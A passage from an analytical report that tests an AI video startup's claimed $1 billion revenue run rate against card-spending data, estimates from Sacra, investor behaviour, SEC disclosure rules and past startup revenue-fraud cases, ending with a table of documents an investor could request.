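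Ramp's data leaves out many of Higgsfield's customers because it covers card and invoice payments by US businesses, not payments by foreign customers or by freelancers using a personal card. Higgsfield says the United States is its largest single market but Europe is its largest region by usage. Ramp's directory draws on more than 85,000 businesses, according to Ramp Economics Lab's *A few underrated trends in AI and software adoption*. Even if each had one Higgsfield subscription, they would make up less than 9% of its subscribers.

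Those businesses aren't typical either. Ramp acknowledges that its customers are larger than most US firms, grow faster and adopt technology more readily. They probably tried AI video earlier than others, so Higgsfield's share among them may differ from its share of the whole market.

The page's biggest limitation is its lack of dollar amounts. It counts a shop on a $17 plan and an agency that spends $50,000 a month as one customer each. Ramp must know what its customers pay Higgsfield, and even an average would help test whether Higgsfield has enough large accounts to support the $1 billion run rate.

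The page also has little data on the four weeks Higgsfield measured. Its monthly table ends in July, and the percentages in its August summary match July's for all three business sizes in the table above. Either Ramp reused the July data or Higgsfield's share stopped rising in August. If the share stopped rising, the jump to $1 billion must have come from growth in the whole market, higher spending per customer, or customers outside Ramp's data.

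In its October press release, Higgsfield cites Ramp as independent evidence that it is the fastest-growing image and video AI vendor, but it does not say which Ramp figures it means. Ramp Economics Lab's *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions*, an October letter, lists both Higgsfield and its rival Runway among fast-growing vendors and adds that businesses use them mostly for social media marketing and advertising. That supports Mashrabov's account of where demand comes from. But the press release cites Ramp in the same paragraph as the $1 billion claim, so a hurried reader could think Ramp had confirmed the revenue.

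### Spending data from Wayflyer and Brex

Wayflyer, which finances online shops, has data on spending by thousands of merchants, a very important group of customers for Higgsfield. In *Higgsfield looks like the fastest-growing AI image and video generation tool*, Cunningham (2026) found that the number of these merchants paying for Higgsfield grew by 83% in the four months after January 2026, while the number paying for the image generator Midjourney grew by 7%. Higgsfield was the second most common tool of its kind, behind Midjourney.

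By the monthly estimates used earlier to work out a full year's revenue, Higgsfield's run rate grew by 84% between January and May. This is close to the growth rate in Wayflyer's data partly by luck, since the estimates for both months are interpolated and Wayflyer's merchants are only one kind of customer. But the two rates should be similar if Higgsfield grew mainly by adding customers, and the steady average of $1,000 per subscriber also suggests that it did. Neither the similar rates nor the steady average fits SaaStr's report that average spending was nearly doubling every quarter.

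Cunningham also provides some of the only outside evidence on how long customers stay. About 43% of merchants who started paying for Higgsfield were still paying six months later, compared with 27% for Runway and 23% for Kling. Higgsfield still lost more than half of these merchants, which is equivalent to losing about 13% of those remaining each month.

This is hard to reconcile with the company's claim of more than 300% net revenue retention from business customers. If only 43% of a group remained and the group's total spending had tripled, the average remaining customer would have to pay about seven times what the average customer paid at the start. A few fast-growing agencies could increase their spending that much, but typical online shops probably couldn't. The 300% figure also seems to cover twelve months, and even fewer merchants would remain by then.

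Wayflyer's figure may be too low, because a merchant who buys an annual plan might not pay again for a year, and Cunningham does not say whether such a merchant counts as lapsed. Cunningham also wants two more quarters of data before relying on the comparison, because the tool is new. Wayflyer warns that its merchants may not represent the wider market.

Brex (2026), another corporate card provider, ranks software vendors by how fast its customers' spending on them is growing. That is closer to revenue than Ramp's count of buyers. But Brex removes any vendor that reports more than $1 billion in annual recurring revenue. Higgsfield's announcement could be enough to disqualify it, so its absence from the ranking would not be evidence for or against the claim.

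### How Sacra makes its estimates

Sacra says its research draws on data that companies share directly, public information, and private conversations with founders, executives, current and former employees, and investors. It uses models to fill gaps between known figures and to project them forward. *Revenue*, a guide to Sacra's data, describes a run rate as roughly the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12.

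Sacra's profile of Higgsfield doesn't independently confirm the September figure, though these methods can produce good estimates. Its run rates for August and September, $700 million and $1 billion, are the same as those the company announced. The profile also cites the company as the source for its subscriber numbers, its growth in business contracts and its claim to have reached break-even. If Higgsfield's September figure were wrong, Sacra's would probably be wrong by the same amount.

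Sacra's January estimate, reported by Asplund, was higher than the company's figure, which suggests that Sacra does some independent modelling or has private information. However, the gap was equal to only about two weeks' growth.

Sacra's $1.35 billion estimate for the end of October is the only recent one that goes beyond what Higgsfield has announced. Sacra may have got the figure from the company or an investor, since Higgsfield was raising money that month, or it may have projected it from earlier growth. The run rate rose from $700 million to $1 billion in about six weeks, or roughly 6% a week, and another five weeks at that rate gives almost exactly $1.35 billion. This match makes the estimate weaker evidence, though it doesn't prove that Sacra projected the number.

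Sacra has written that private companies' revenue data is "hard to trust", partly because writers mix up ARR, run rates and past revenue. It gave this warning when it launched Sacra Signals, a product that links revenue figures to their published sources. The product covered 30 companies at launch, but not Higgsfield. In a disclaimer on its Higgsfield profile, Sacra makes no promise that the information is accurate or complete.

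### What investors may have seen

Investors who put hundreds of millions of dollars into a company normally ask for its accounts, bank records, largest contracts and customer retention data. DST Global, Goldman Sachs Alternatives and the other investors in the August round probably saw much of this. The round closed before the four weeks used to calculate the $1 billion figure, so their review could support the $700 million figure at best. BNN Bloomberg attributes even that figure to the company, not to the investors.

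TCV and NVIDIA's investment is more useful evidence about the September figure because Higgsfield announced it on 23 October, late enough for both firms to have examined the daily sales for those four weeks and seen whether sales held up afterwards. A TCV partner praised the pace of "market adoption" in the press release, but neither firm confirmed a revenue figure, and the release does not mention an audit.

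Their decision to invest is still indirect evidence. Investors pay for what they think a company will become, and they might have accepted the same price if the true run rate had been $900 million. They often buy preferred shares, which entitle them to be repaid before ordinary shareholders if the company sells for a low price. Higgsfield has not published the terms of the investment, but such protection would make an investor less worried about a moderately overstated run rate. NVIDIA also supplies Higgsfield's chips, which gives it a reason to invest besides the return on its shares.

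Accel, Menlo Ventures and GFT Ventures invested again in August, which suggests they liked what they had seen as shareholders. But existing investors have less reason to be sceptical in public, because a higher valuation raises the value of the shares they already hold.

### Stripe dashboards and Emergent's weekly figures

Higgsfield does not appear to have published the Stripe dashboards that Mashrabov mentioned to SaaStr, and its October press release gives the $1 billion figure without supporting data.

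A dashboard would show how much customers really paid each week and how many payments the company refunded or customers disputed, but it would not show revenue. If sales of annual plans were growing by 20% a month, as assumed earlier, Higgsfield would have collected about $125 million in September while earning $83 million. A dashboard showing $125 million would therefore be consistent with a $1 billion run rate. One showing only $83 million would suggest that Higgsfield had counted payments as revenue, unless sales of annual plans had stopped growing.

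Payments can also include sales tax that the company must pass on to governments. If 30% of Higgsfield's sales carried a 20% tax, the tax alone would make payments 6% higher than sales. Large corporate customers often pay by bank transfer, so some of their payments might not appear in Stripe. The dashboard would also leave out what Higgsfield owes its model suppliers and how many of their credits customers have used.

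In February 2026, Emergent, an eight-month-old startup whose AI tool builds software from plain-language instructions, said its ARR had passed $100 million after doubling within a month. Founders and executives on X questioned the number and the method behind it, and Emergent's founder, Mukund Jha, responded with a snapshot of weekly revenue, according to Financial Express.

Weekly revenue is much more informative than a single run rate because it shows whether a company reached a level once or kept it up. Higgsfield's $1 billion run rate requires about $19 million a week. Thirteen weekly totals, from July to September, would show whether the four weeks it chose were part of a steady rise or included one exceptional week.

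The argument about Emergent continued after the snapshot, which still came from the company, and grew into a wider debate about whether ARR suits AI startups. Alok Goyal of Stellaris Venture Partners told Financial Express that his firm looks at invoiced income instead of an extrapolated figure. Abhishek Srivastava of Kae Capital suggested annualising 90 days of usage and also looking at retention for each group of customers. Goyal's approach would not suit Higgsfield's annual plans, because each invoice covers service the company has yet to provide.

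### What the law requires

Public companies in the United States have to explain figures like this more fully. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, issued guidance in the Federal Register (2020) on metrics that companies publish in the part of their filings where management discusses results. The SEC generally expects a company to define such a metric clearly, explain how it is calculated, and say why it is useful to investors and how managers use it. The company should also consider whether readers need to know about any estimates behind the number.

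Under the guidance, a company that changes its method should consider disclosing what changed, why, and how the change affected the new figure and earlier ones, as far as these matter to investors. If the change is significant, the company may need to recalculate the earlier figures. It should also consider whether it has effective internal controls to keep the metric accurate and consistent.

Higgsfield is private, so this guidance does not apply to its press releases. If it did, the company would have to define "annualised revenue" and say how it treats annual plans and unused credits. It would also have to consider explaining why Mashrabov multiplied by 12 in one interview while the September calculation used 13. Anthropic makes this kind of disclosure in the filing for its share sale, where it describes its formula and warns about the formula's limits.

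Fraud rules apply to private companies too, because their shares are securities. SEC Rule 10b-5 bans false statements about important facts in connection with buying or selling securities, and it bans leaving out important facts when that would make a statement misleading. A company can therefore annualise four good weeks if it explains what it did, but it could break the rule if it told investors that those weeks were typical when it knew they weren't.

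HeadSpin, a private Silicon Valley company that sold tools for testing mobile apps, illustrates the rule. It raised more than $100 million between 2017 and 2020. Its founder and chief executive, Manish Lachwani, later admitted giving investors inflated revenue and ARR, according to *Silicon Valley Start-Up Founder Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, a press release from the US Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. He had counted customers who never agreed to pay, overstated the amounts real customers had agreed to pay, and kept counting customers who had left. He also sent altered invoices to the company's accountant.

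HeadSpin's board uncovered the problem in an internal investigation and cut the company's valuation from $1.1 billion to $300 million, the SEC (2021) said when it charged Lachwani. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud and securities fraud in 2023, and a judge sentenced him in 2024 to 18 months in prison and a $1 million fine. HeadSpin settled without a penalty or admitting or denying the allegations. The SEC's *Remediation Helps Tech Company Avoid Penalties* (2022) credits the company with repaying investors and improving how it reported deals.

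HeadSpin reported false figures, which is very different from choosing a flattering formula. There is no known allegation that Higgsfield invented customers, altered invoices or otherwise falsified its revenue. Forbes criticized the company in February for its marketing and the content it distributed.

The case is still useful for deciding what to check. The law firm Miller & Chevalier notes that Lachwani alone controlled the spreadsheet that tracked ARR and often sent the bookkeeper numbers without supporting documents. Anyone verifying a run rate should therefore trace it to records that the chief executive doesn't control. Card payments by Higgsfield's subscribers leave such records at the payment processor. Its business contracts need closer checking because, as at HeadSpin, the total depends on what each customer has actually agreed to pay.

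Even bank records are reliable only if they come straight from the bank. The SEC alleged that the former chief executive of SKAEL, another San Francisco startup, claimed more than ten times its true recurring revenue and forged bank statements to show payments that customers never made.

The SEC has continued to bring such cases. In August 2026 it settled with the AI startup GenesisAI and its former chief executive over alleged misstatements about revenue, valuation and customer demand, according to Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026). In October its enforcement director told Reuters that the agency was monitoring AI companies' disclosures, according to *SEC Warns AI Companies Over Misleading Disclosures* (2026) by the law firm Gesmer Updegrove. The article does not accuse any particular company of misconduct.

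### Documents an investor should request

An investor considering Higgsfield could settle most of the open questions with seven sets of documents.

| Document | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| Daily recognised revenue for 2026, split into annual plans, monthly plans, credits and business contracts | Whether the four weeks were typical and whether sales held up afterwards |
| The formula behind each published run rate, with older figures recalculated using the September method | How fast the company really grew |
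| Monthly balances of money received for service not yet delivered, including unused credits | Whether Higgsfield counted advance payments as revenue |
| Payment and bank records sent directly by Stripe and the banks | Whether customers paid, and how much they later got back |
| The largest business contracts, confirmed with the customers | Whether the contracts are real, when they start and what each customer must pay |
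| Supplier contracts and invoices, with the auditor's view on gross and net revenue | How much of each sale Higgsfield keeps and whether it should report the full price |
| Spending and cancellations for each month's new customers | Whether customers stay, and whether a few large accounts hide the loss of many small ones |

Audited accounts for 2025 would help the investor understand the company's accounting policy, but they would cover a period when the run rate was no more than about $200 million. To check the $1 billion figure, the investor should start with the daily revenue and reconcile it with the payment records and the balance of service paid for but not yet delivered. If the three agree, the four-week total is probably sound, and the investor can concentrate on costs and retention.
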